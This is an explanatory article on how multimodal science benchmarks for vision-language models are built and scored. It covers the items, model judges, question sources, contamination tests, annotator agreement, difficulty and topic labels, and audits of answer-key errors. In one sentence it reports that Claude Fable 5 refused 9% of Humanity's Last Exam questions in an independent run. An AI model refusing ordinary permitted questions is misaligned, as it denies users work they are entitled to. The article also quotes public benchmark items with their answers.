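# Evaluating vision-language models on scientific reasoning: how benchmarks are built and what their accuracy scores show

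## What a multimodal science benchmark is and how it produces a score

A multimodal science benchmark is a fixed set of science questions, some or all with pictures, that researchers use to measure what share of them an AI model answers correctly. "Multimodal" means that the input comes in more than one form, here text and pictures such as circuit diagrams, graphs of functions, maps, and drawings of molecules and cells. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model. Researchers use the scores to compare models and to see which kinds of problems models still get wrong.

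The systems under test are vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. A current example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists as taking text and images as input and producing text. *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the basic design. A vision encoder, which is a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, feeds a large language model, which processes those numbers together with the words of the question and writes a reply. Most models in the survey encode the picture only once, at the start, so even sound reasoning afterwards cannot recover a detail the encoder missed.

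An item is one benchmark question, along with its correct answer and any picture or answer options. The recorded correct answers make up the answer key. In a multiple-choice item, the model must pick from a set of options, usually four. An open-ended item has no options, so the model must produce the answer, which may be a number, a formula or a sentence. Most benchmarks also include metadata, which are labels for each item's subject, topic, difficulty and question type. Researchers can use these labels to break down the score, which is nearly always accuracy, the share of items marked correct.

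### One item, from picture to mark

*MMSciBench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of Chinese high-school problems, including a physics item that has all of these parts. Its picture shows two identical right-angled glass prisms with their AC faces parallel, and an unknown transparent medium fills the gap between them. A thin beam of single-coloured light enters the first prism at right angles to its AB face, and numbered lines mark the paths it might take out of the second. Option A is any of lines 1, 2 and 3, option B any of 4, 5 and 6, option C any of 7, 8 and 9, and option D only 4 or 6. The key is B.

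The physics takes a few lines. The beam passes straight through the AB face and meets the AC face at some angle $\theta_1$. Snell's law, which relates the angles on the two sides of a boundary to the refractive indices of the materials, applies once where the light leaves the first prism and again where it enters the second:

$$n_{\text{glass}} \sin\theta_1 = n_{\text{medium}} \sin\theta_2 = n_{\text{glass}} \sin\theta_3$$

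So $\theta_3 = \theta_1$, and the light in the second prism travels in its original direction. The unknown medium can change only the beam's sideways position. The beam shifts one way if the medium's index is higher than that of glass, the other way if it is lower, and not at all if the two are equal. The three possible rays are parallel and appear as lines 4, 5 and 6 in the drawing. Option D is a distractor for students who forget that the two indices might be equal.

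Only the picture shows which numbers belong to which rays. A shrewd guesser can still get some help from option D, which singles out two lines from the correct group. The metadata list a difficulty of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chapter "Snell's Law", the module "Light and Its Applications" and the domain "Quantum Mechanics", although the problem belongs to classical optics.

To score models on this item, Ye and colleagues inserted it into a prompt that was the same for every model and included an instruction to answer in Chinese. A model responds in free text, typically an explanation of the optics that includes the letter of its chosen answer. Ye and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a model judge, a language model that decides whether a response matches the answer key. For a multiple-choice item, the judge received the key and the response, without the question, and returned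 one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

Open-ended answers are harder to judge, so for these items the judge also received the question. One such item gives the equation for a shell's path and asks for the gun's maximum range and the greatest horizontal distance at which the shell can hit an object flying 3.2 kilometres up. The answer key lists 10 kilometres and 6 kilometres. A model that gets only the first figure right receives no credit, because the judge's instructions require every part to be correct.

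Each item thus ends as a 1 or a 0, and accuracy is the average of these marks:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of items and $m_i$ is the mark on item $i$. MMSciBench has 4,482 items, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.77%, or 2,858 correct answers. Each item, including the prism item, counts for about 0.02 percentage points of the score. A model that guesses B on the prism item gets the same mark as one that traces the ray.

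### From ScienceQA to the exam-based sets

ScienceQA, released in 2022, is an early large set of this kind. It has 21,208 school-level multiple-choice questions, about half of which include a picture. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the question "Will these magnets attract or repel each other?" The text gives two options and a hint about what magnets do, and the drawing shows which poles face each other. When a small model was prompted to explain its reasoning without the drawing, its explanation contained invented pole positions and its answer was wrong.

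Models soon scored well on ScienceQA. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with about 200 million parameters, very small even for 2023, on the benchmark's training questions, and it reached 81.63% from the text alone. In a two-stage version, where the model wrote an explanation before it answered, adding information from the picture raised accuracy from 78.57% to 85.31%. Because a small model can score above 80% without the pictures, the benchmark leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

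MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding) moved the questions up to college level, and nearly all of them include images. A harder version, MMMU-Pro, followed in 2024. According to LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, MMMU-Pro removed questions that models could answer from text alone, added answer options, and introduced a setting in which the question appears inside the image. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 percentage points lower on it than on MMMU.

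Other benchmarks take their questions from real exams and competitions. M3Exam (2023) uses school exams in nine languages. EXAMS-V (2024) uses exams in eleven languages and puts each question's text and figures in a single image. GAOKAO-MM (2024) uses China's college entrance exam, the gaokao, and OlympiadBench (2024) uses competition problems. Ye and colleagues published MMSciBench in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025. SciVQR (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines questions from competitions, entrance exams, graduate exams and textbooks. Most of the benchmark sizes below, including the rounded ones, come from comparisons by Ye and colleagues and Guo and colleagues.

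| Benchmark | Source of questions | Subjects | Size | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (2022) | School material | 5 science subjects | 21,208 | English | Multiple-choice |
| M3Exam (2023) | School exams | Many | 12,000 | 9 languages | Multiple-choice |
| MMMU (2024) | College exams, quizzes, textbooks | Many, 5 of them in science | 11,550 | English | Mostly multiple-choice |
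| GAOKAO-MM (2024) | College entrance exam | Maths, physics, others | 650 | Chinese | Multiple-choice |
| EXAMS-V (2024) | School exams | 20 | 21,000 | 11 languages | Multiple-choice |
| OlympiadBench (2024) | Competitions | Maths, physics | 8,000 | English, Chinese | Open-ended |
| MMSciBench (2025) | High-school problems | Maths, physics | 4,482 | Chinese | 77% multiple-choice, 23% open-ended |
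| SciVQR (2026) | Competitions, exams, textbooks | 6 sciences, maths included | 3,254 | 82% English, 18% Chinese | 78% multiple-choice, 22% open-ended |

A benchmark's size is a poor predictor of how long it stays useful. SciVQR is new and includes questions up to graduate level, but two models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had already scored 79.3% on it when Guo and colleagues published.

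### MMSciBench's items and first scores

MMSciBench is a good worked example because it mixes question formats, includes items with and without pictures, and has published counts for every combination. Teachers wrote the solutions and rated the difficulty. Ye and colleagues kept only items rated 0.7 or harder, with at most one picture each.

| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
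| Maths, with picture | 260 | 197 | 457 |
| Maths, text only | 500 | 319 | 819 |
| Physics, with picture | 450 | 260 | 710 |
| Physics, text only | 2,257 | 239 | 2,496 |
| All items | 3,467 | 1,015 | 4,482 |

Only 1,167 of the items counted in this table, or 26%, have a picture, which is surprising for a multimodal benchmark. Text-only multiple-choice physics questions make up just over half of the set, so they affect the overall score more than all the other questions combined.

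Ye and colleagues ran five VLMs on the full set. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 63.77%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B with 56.11%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 53.95% and GPT-4o with 50.94%. Meta's Llama-3.2-90B came last with 31.19%.

All five models date from 2024 and have long been superseded, and the same paper contains an early sign of how quickly that would happen. On the 457 maths items with pictures, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.70%, while OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 67.40%. The five headline scores still illustrate how an accuracy figure is produced, but they don't show what VLMs can do now.

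### Scores in 2026

Scores on the original MMMU have clustered in the mid-80s. AI Stats, another site that collects published results, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus at 86% in April 2026, less than two points above GPT-5's score from the previous August. On MMMU-Pro, LLM Stats ranked GPT-5.4 first among 42 models in May 2026, with 81.2% against an average of 64.3%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 had taken the lead on MMMU-Pro by the summer.

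The steepest rise is on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools, according to Anthropic figures reproduced on the blog of Vellum, a software company. Most of the exam's questions have no picture, so the rise is mainly evidence of better knowledge and reasoning, and only slightly of better diagram reading.

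Whether a model can use tools also affects its score. Vellum reports that the preceding model, Claude Fable 5, scored 57.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 63.8% with them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent run in which the same model refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. These scores span almost eleven points because the testers ran the benchmark differently.

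Two sets from November 2026 are more informative about pictures. One is from Google DeepMind. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) 
presents 544 deliberately easy everyday prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The five best models get 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across the 18 models tested, 73% of wrong answers are failures of visual perception, and giving a model more time to reason helps much less with perception than with text. The prompts don't test science, but models process physics diagrams through the same vision encoder.

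The other set consists of scientific images, such as gels, plasmid digests and ancestry diagrams. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks, and models may run code and enlarge or crop the images. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. Under this rule, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64%, GPT-6 Astra 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 61%. GPT-6 Astra solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, so giving credit for a single correct answer would have raised its score by about twelve points.

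One of these tasks is to estimate the molecular weight of a protein from its position on a gel. The protein appears as a faint spot, numbered 22, in an image about 400 pixels wide. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold, looked at it and gave the correct range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 drew grids and reference lines, viewed the image 20 times and answered 50 to 70 kilodaltons. It had apparently measured the position of the printed label and its arrow instead of the spot.

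## Choosing where the questions come from

Builders of science benchmarks get their questions mainly from schoolteachers' question banks, past exam papers, experts who write new questions, and figures in research papers. The source largely determines whether anyone knows how well people do on the questions and whether the questions were already in models' training data.

### Four sources

School question banks are large and follow a curriculum, so a benchmark builder can choose questions by topic. The questions often come with worked solutions. MMSciBench draws on such material. Ye and colleagues released the benchmark under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any reuse. They also adjusted teachers' difficulty ratings to fit students' test scores.

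The weak point of a question bank is where its questions come from. Ye and colleagues report that teachers curated and annotated the questions, which leaves open who wrote them and where they had appeared before. A teacher's collection can include textbook exercises and old test questions that are already online with their solutions.

Past examination papers have a known date, and examiners have usually vetted them. Pass marks and top scores are often public. *Overview of ImageCLEF 2025* (Dimitrov, Hee and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition set of 3,565 questions in 13 languages, mostly from PDFs of recent school exams. The same PDFs supplied the correct answers, so one annotator per question was enough. For Kazakh, the team instead scanned printed textbooks, which are less likely than PDFs to be in a model's training data. Real exams contain a lot of text, though, and only 1,332 of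 the questions (37%) include a table, figure or other visual element.

Experts can also write questions from scratch. Models trained before the questions were written cannot have seen them, and the builder can choose the topics and agree the rights in advance. Writing the questions takes a lot of labour; the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, for example, lists about 1,100 authors. New questions also have no human scores until the builder finds people to answer them, and they may contain errors that thousands of exam candidates would have noticed.

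Research papers contain a huge number of real scientific images. MMSci, a 2024 dataset built from them, has about 108,000 items in 72 subjects. However, the images don't follow a syllabus, and many of the articles are online, along with the captions that explain the figures.

| Source | Curriculum coverage | Quality | Human results | Licence | Exposure to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
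| School question banks | Broad, easy to balance by topic | Solutions often included, standard varies | Student scores may exist but are seldom public | Depends on who owns the bank | Hard to establish |
| Past exam papers | Whatever the examiners set that year | Examiners have vetted the questions | Totals and pass marks often public | Free to read, reuse rights vary | High, except for the newest papers |
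| New expert questions | Whatever the builder commissions | Depends on the review | None at first | Builder can set the terms | None until release |
| Research figures | No syllabus | Real images, but the questions need checking | None at first | Varies by journal | High for open-access articles |

### From a large pool to a small benchmark

Whatever the source, most of the work is discarding questions. Ye and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with missing information, then kept only questions with a well-defined, quantifiable answer, a difficulty of at least 0.7, and at most one picture.

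These rules make marking easier, but they narrow what the benchmark can test. Requiring a definite answer tends to exclude proofs and sketches, which are a fair part of school science. The one-picture limit excludes questions that ask students to compare separate images. Ye and colleagues concede that the difficulty threshold may have excluded some useful edge cases. Removing duplicates stops one question from counting twice, but it does not check whether the question also appears elsewhere on the internet.

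Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) chose the questions for *VisScience* mainly to cover the curriculum. They gathered 450,000 school questions with pictures and kept 3,000, a thousand each in maths, physics and chemistry. They required every curriculum topic to appear, gave common topics priority, and varied the difficulty. They replaced incomplete questions with others on the same topic. Even so, plane geometry makes up 43.6% of the maths questions and algebraic operations only 15.4%. This is probably largely because every question needed a picture, which geometry problems usually have and algebra problems often don't.

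Jian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started *CSVQA* with about 100,000 raw entries from publicly available Chinese high-school textbooks and exam papers. They discarded proofs, drawing tasks, entries without pictures, and question-and-answer pairs that a language model flagged as mismatched. A final selection by hand left 1,378 items, or 1.4% of the original entries.

SciVQR relied more on people from the start. Guo and colleagues recruited more than 20 postgraduates to collect questions from 15 competitions, 9 college entrance exams, and 6 college or graduate exams and textbooks, leaving out sources with copyright restrictions. Removing poor images and duplicates reduced the set from about 5,000 questions to 3,254. The team identified duplicates by word overlap and Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Both measures catch lightly edited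 copies but can miss the same problem written in different words.

Guo and colleagues chose questions that can't be answered without the picture, partly to limit the effect of training data. This is weak protection, because a model that has memorised a question's text and answer doesn't need the picture.

### mmJEE-Eval, a benchmark from a single exam

*mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) takes its questions from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. It uses the 2019 to 2025 editions, when the exam was available in both English and Hindi. Candidates sit two papers covering physics, chemistry and maths, and lose marks for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

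Mukherjee and Ghosh drew a box around every question by hand because software for splitting up PDFs failed on matching questions and on layouts that changed from year to year. A model receives each question, including its text, as a screenshot. Because some exam papers lacked an official answer key, Mukherjee and Ghosh combined the available official keys with solutions from five coaching institutes and took the majority answer, which was unanimous for 1,326 items.

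The benchmark has 1,460 items, but this counts the English and Hindi versions separately, so there are only about 730 different questions. A diagram is required for 442 of the items (30%). Mukherjee and Ghosh released the set under the permissive MIT licence, on the grounds that the exam papers are public. A more cautious builder might ask the exam authority first, because publicly available documents can't always be relicensed freely.

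They tested 17 models between July and October 2025, running each ten times. They also tested whether some of the models could correct their own mistakes, and those models seldom could. The table below shows the nine strongest models. "Closed" models are available only through their makers, while anyone can download the weights of "open" ones.

| Model | Type | All items | 2025 items | 2025 exam marks (of 360) | MMMU |
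|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 83.9% | 79.5% | 295 | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 82.6% | 79.8% | 300 | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 81.2% | 77.4% | 285 | 84.0% |
| o3 | Closed | 77.4% | 72.7% | 241 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 75.3% | 71.3% | 259 | 80.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 50.9% | 43.8% | 129 | 73.4% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 44.6% | 46.2% | 134 | 78.7% |
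| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 40.4% | 37.1% | 122 | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 29.8% | 30.6% | 79 | 64.9% |

The paper's abstract gives scores on the 2025 questions of 77 to 84% for the leading closed models and 37 to 45% for open ones. But in the detailed results, 77 to 84% is the range for GPT-5, o3 and the two Gemini models over all seven years. On the 2025 questions alone, those four models scored 73 to 80%, and the three best open models scored 37 to 46%. The detailed figures are the better ones to quote.

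The choice of exam greatly affected how the models compared. Qwen3 VL trailed GPT-5 by 5.5 points on MMMU and by 39 points on mmJEE-Eval. Some of that gap has to do with language. Llama 4 Maverick answered 19% of the question pairs correctly only in English and 10% only in Hindi, so testing in English alone would have shown a smaller gap for this model.

Using a real exam also lets researchers compare models with the people who took it. In 2025 the top candidate scored 332 marks out of 360, and the qualifying mark was 74. Candidates lose marks for wrong answers, so they skip questions they are unsure of. Mukherjee and Ghosh imitated this by sampling ten answers to each multiple-choice question and leaving it blank if too few of them agreed. This helped weak models most. InternVL3 8B, a small open model, went from −22 marks to 13, while GPT-5 rose only from 291 to 295. Scored this way, the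 five closed models in the table placed above the 90th percentile of candidates, although the candidates had only one attempt and a time limit.

### How published questions reach a model

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. As *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes, developers typically train the vision encoder and the language model on internet-scale data, then fine-tune the combined system on selected image-text pairs. Exam questions can enter the training data at either stage.

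Exam questions and their answers can enter a model's training data in several ways. Exam authorities post the exam papers online, and coaching institutes post worked solutions. Research teams then turn the papers into benchmarks and upload them, neatly formatted with answers, to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. MMSciBench, CSVQA and mmJEE-Eval are all available there. Mukherjee and Ghosh advise against training on their benchmark, but they have no way to enforce this.

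Benchmark questions can leak into training data without their images. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) examined twelve VLMs on five benchmarks and found significant contamination, particularly in proprietary models and older benchmarks. They traced some of it to the language model's text-only training, before it was trained on images.

### Testing for contamination

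A researcher with access to the training data can search it for benchmark questions. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared three general-purpose multimodal benchmarks with three public training sets, using an automatic image similarity score with a cutoff of 0.9. In the worst cases, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a match in a training set, and 33.13% of its image-and-text pairs did. The largest training set held 100 million examples, far fewer than models train on, so the real overlap could be higher. But outsiders can't search the private data used to train GPT or Gemini. The method may also mislead on science diagrams, because two circuit drawings can look almost identical but belong to questions with different answers.

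**Newer questions.** Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on the 2019 to 2024 JEE questions and 79.5% on those from 2025. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also fell, by four to five points. The largest fall in Mukherjee and Ghosh's data, 8.1 points, was for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, although they conclude that closed models rely more on memorised questions than open ones do. They call the contamination modest.

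It is hard to know how much of this change comes from memorization. The 2025 paper may have been harder, and it contributes only about 95 different questions, so a change of four or five points could be chance. Most of the small open models held steady or gained a point or two, but several of them scored around 10%, barely better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall whatever was in their training data.

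The test also goes out of date quickly, because models trained after the 2025 exam's answers came out on June 2, 2025 may have seen them. For testing models of late 2026, the 2025 exam probably has no advantage over older exams. Mukherjee and Ghosh plan to add about 190 new items every June. The ImageCLEF questions are also out of date in this sense, because Dimitrov and colleagues have published the test answers.

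**Altered questions.** Another approach is to change a question so that its answer changes too. MMSciBench's cannon question, about hitting a flying object with a shell, is easy to alter in this way. Working through the published solution with a general height $h$ for the object, in kilometres, gives a greatest horizontal distance of

$$a_{\max} = \sqrt{100 - 20h}$$

The answer is 6 kilometres at the original height of 3.2 kilometres and 8 kilometres at a height of 1.8 kilometres. A model that has memorised the published answer will tend to give 6 kilometres in both cases.

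The same can be done with pictures. Another MMSciBench item shows part of the graph of $y = \sin(\omega x + \varphi)$ and asks which of four expressions match it. The curve crosses the horizontal axis at $\pi/6$ and $2\pi/3$ and is positive at zero, so the correct options are B, $\sin(\pi/3 - 2x)$, and C, $\cos(2x + \pi/6)$. If the curve is turned upside down and the options are left unchanged, the only match is D, $\cos(5\pi/6 - 2x)$. A model that still answers B and C has either misread the graph or memorized the original.

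*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* turns this idea into an automated procedure. Given a road photograph and a question about the speed limit, for example, the procedure changes the picture's meaning but keeps its overall composition. It aims to make the new version no harder than the original, so an uncontaminated model should do about as well as before, and a clear drop points to contamination. The Sci-ρ benchmark has a similar check built in, because it generates several variants of each question from a template.

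**Completing an item.** A tester can also check whether a model has seen a benchmark question by giving it the beginning and asking for the rest. If the model reproduces the exact wording, it has almost certainly seen the question. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question. A model that produces only text also can't redraw a missing diagram, so it can't be asked to complete that part of a question.

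Rewording a question defeats both this test and searches for matching text. *DVD* (2026) uses the term "variant contamination" for training on questions that are logically equivalent to test items but worded differently. Suppose a training question replaces the cannon with a fountain and kilometres with metres but keeps the same equation, so the answers are still 10 and 6. A model trained on the fountain question has in effect practised the cannon question, though the two share few words. It might even answer correctly if the height changed, provided it had learned the method from a worked solution. It is debatable whether that should count against the model, since students prepare for exams in much the same way.

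The detection methods also disagree. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) tested five of them on language models whose exposure to the test data was known. Some suggested contamination in traditional benchmarks, but the methods gave inconsistent results on newer, harder ones. A benchmark builder who reports finding no contamination should therefore name the method used and give the date each question first became public, so that readers can compare that date with a model's training cutoff if the developer discloses it.

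## Writing answer keys, worked solutions and labels

Once a builder has chosen the questions, someone has to record the correct answer to each one, and usually a worked solution and labels for topic and difficulty. For MMSciBench, 12 high-school teachers did most of this work, each with at least five years' experience teaching maths or physics. At least three of them independently rated each question's difficulty and wrote its solution and explanation. Ye and colleagues report that disagreements went to a senior teacher or the teachers' own instructors.

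Having several teachers solve each question independently is a good way to catch wrong answers. If three teachers each get 5% of the questions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will be wrong on only about 0.7% of the questions, and a wrong answer will win a majority only if two make the same mistake. Real mistakes are less independent, because a misprint in a figure misleads everyone and teachers trained on the same textbooks tend to make the same errors.

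Anyone can also check a worked solution by redoing it. One MMSciBench item shows a histogram of patients' ages and asks for the mean. The printed solution uses a height of 0.012 for the bar covering ages 60 to 70. With that height, the frequencies add up to 0.95 and the mean is 44.65 years, but the answer key gives 47.9. A height of 0.017 makes the frequencies add up to 1 and the mean 47.9, so the key is right and the solution contains an error. The error doesn't affect a model's score if only the final answer is marked, but it could if a researcher used the solution to score individual steps.

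### Agreement between annotators

For the difficulty ratings, Ye and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree. The other term, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same mix of ratings as before, but at random. Suppose two teachers sort 100 questions into "hard" and "not hard":

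| | Teacher B: hard | Teacher B: not hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A: hard | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Teacher A: not hard | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 91 of the 100 questions, so observed agreement is $p_o = 0.91$. Chance agreement is $0.50 \times 0.51 + 0.50 \times 0.49 = 0.50$, and kappa is $0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82$.

If nearly all the questions are hard, both teachers might call 86 of them hard and 5 not hard, and split on the other 9 as before. They still agree on 91%, but they would agree on 83% by chance, and kappa falls to 0.48. A reader therefore needs to know how the ratings were spread. In the finished MMSciBench, 96% of the items have the same difficulty rating, so a kappa of 0.82 would be remarkable. It would be easier to reach in the larger pool before selection. Ye and colleagues don't say which set they used.

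Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but 12 teachers form 66 possible pairs. A single figure could therefore be an average over pairs, the result for one pair, or a related statistic for larger groups, such as Fleiss' kappa.

Unweighted kappa also treats ratings as unordered categories, so a disagreement between 0.7 and 0.8 counts as much as one between 0.7 and 0.1. If one teacher always rated questions 0.1 higher than another, they would rank the questions identically, but their kappa would be zero or below because their ratings never matched. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and an intraclass correlation treats the ratings as numbers. Without knowing which calculation produced the 0.82, a reader can take it only as a sign that the teachers broadly agreed. The 0.82 also covers only difficulty, and Ye and colleagues give no agreement figure for the answers, which matter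 far more to the score.

### Difficulty labels

On MMSciBench's difficulty scale, 1 is hardest. In classical test practice, by contrast, an item's difficulty is the proportion of students who answer it correctly, so a higher number means an easier item. If 300 of 1,000 students solve a question, its classical difficulty is 0.3, and a scale with 1 as hardest might record it as 0.7. But Ye and colleagues published neither the student scores behind their adjusted ratings nor the formula, so an MMSciBench rating of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of students can solve the item.

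The direction matters because on a classical scale, MMSciBench's minimum rating of 0.7 would have kept the easy questions and removed the hard ones. One printed item might make a reader suspicious, because it is rated 0.7 but takes only a few textbook formulas. A force of 10 newtons pulls a 5-kilogram object from rest along a frictionless surface for three seconds, and the student must find the work done, the average power and the final power.

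The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix settle the matter in favour of the stated direction:

| Model | Maths, rated 0.7 | Maths, rated 0.8 | Physics, rated 0.7 | Physics, rated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.91% | 33.97% | 66.95% | 24.14% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.77% | 19.23% | 64.72% | 20.69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.29% | 23.72% | 61.00% | 10.34% |
| GPT-4o | 37.68% | 23.72% | 57.22% | 20.69% |
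| Llama-3.2-90B | 17.68% | 9.62% | 37.20% | 10.34% |

In both subjects, all five models score lower on the items rated 0.8. If the scale were inverted, all five would have scored much lower on the easier questions, which is hard to believe.

The number of items in each group can also be worked out from the percentages. Only 185 are rated 0.8, 156 in maths and 29 in physics, and the other 4,297 are all rated 0.7. Pictures don't explain the drop in maths, since 31% of the maths items rated 0.8 have one, against 37% of those rated 0.7. Answer format might explain part of it, but the appendix doesn't separate multiple-choice from open-ended items at each rating. Because 96% of the items have the same rating, the label is of little use for breaking down a score.

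There is little evidence on whether human difficulty ratings predict model accuracy. The teachers' ratings clearly did for the five models above. They also did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on maths items with pictures, where its accuracy fell from 39.85% at the lower difficulty level to 18.75% at the higher. OpenAI's o1, by far the strongest model on those items, scored 67.24% at the lower level and 68.75% at the higher. Ye and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but there are only 48 such items at the higher level (0.8), and o1 got 33 of them right where its lower-level rate would predict 32. The ratings may stop predicting accuracy once a model is good enough, but one model and 48 items are too few to show that.

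Some results suggest that questions people find easy can still be hard for models. Kelly and colleagues built everyday prompts that people find straightforward, grouped them in families of four, and required models to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. On that measure, the five best of the 18 models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest scored under 20%. However, they selected the prompts partly for "shock value", meaning how surprising it is when a frontier model fails, so the results can show that such failures exist but not how common they are among questions that people find easy.

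Some benchmark builders skip human ratings and define difficulty by what models get wrong. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) drops 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2 because seven frontier models solved them in all five attempts, and scores new models on the remaining 40. This leaves more room for scores to improve, but "hard" then means hard for the models available when the questions were filtered.

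### Topic labels

MMSciBench labels each question with a domain, a module within that domain and a chapter within that module. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the labels from a list of categories based on the Chinese high-school curriculum, and curriculum specialists checked them. The paper doesn't report how many labels the specialists changed.

The specialists kept the prism item's "Quantum Mechanics" label. Its module and chapter are right, so the fault probably lies in the category list. The physics domains named in the paper are classical mechanics, electrodynamics and quantum mechanics, none of which obviously covers ray optics. If the list puts all of optics under quantum mechanics, GPT-4o applied it correctly and the specialists confirmed the choice, but every ray-tracing question would count towards a model's "Quantum Mechanics" score. Renaming the domain "Optics and modern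 physics" would fix this without relabelling any items.

Giving each item a single path through the categories causes a different problem, because an item can reasonably fit more than one. The cannon question is under "Plane Analytic Geometry", but its own explanation describes it as a test of functions, equations and basic inequalities. A model that is weak at inequalities would lose marks in geometry, and readers of the breakdown would wrongly conclude that it is weak at geometry. The middle level also sometimes adds no information. For example, the sine-graph item has "Functions" as both its domain and its module.

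These labels matter because people draw conclusions from them. Ye and colleagues, for instance, report that Gemini 1.5 Pro led overall but fell behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on magnetic fields. Such a finding is unreliable if the questions are mislabelled, and topic subsets are often small, which adds to the uncertainty.

Questions can be labelled by the operation a solver has to perform on the images, as well as by curriculum topic. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks, which used different names for the same skill. It sorts the questions into seven categories, mostly by operation, such as counting across images or spotting a change between them. The builder of a science benchmark could record both the topic and the operation, so that a low score on circuits could be traced to reading the diagram or to applying Ohm's law.

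Whatever the scheme, people checking machine-made labels should label a sample themselves before they see the machine's choices, because a plausible suggestion is easy to accept too readily. Cho and colleagues did a similar blind check on answers. Their reviewers solved rewritten questions before seeing the key and got 94% right.

### Errors in the answer key

A wrong difficulty label affects only the breakdown of scores by difficulty, but a wrong answer in the key changes the overall score. The best-studied case of answer-key errors is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI crowdsourced its questions from experts and ran a bug bounty for faulty ones until March 2025, but later audits still found many errors.

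*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers the physics questions. Its reviewers excluded multiple-choice and factual-recall questions and closely examined the remaining 99, which needed several steps of physical reasoning. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. This error rate may not hold for the whole exam, since it comes from one demanding type of question.

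Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the repeated stress on a metal part to the number of cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles, and the reference answer uses $10^7$, but $10^6$ is equally standard. With a typical exponent of about −0.1, this choice changes the stress by roughly a fifth, too much for a marker to attribute to rounding. Stating the assumed number in the question would have removed the ambiguity.

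*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit and covers all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and worked solution separately. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision after the models' results were compared with the key. Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, keeping each question's original purpose, and this produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain because settling them would take specialist knowledge or assumptions that the auditors lacked.

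The 73% figure counts all revised items, including any that had a correct answer but a flawed explanation, so it is not the key's error rate. Of the audit's 19 defect categories, 10 concern only the worked solution. The change in scores is a better guide to how many questions or answers were wrong. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average with the verified version, and 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If the two versions contained the same items and the whole gain came from the faulty ones, the faulty items would make up between 18% and 33% of the exam.

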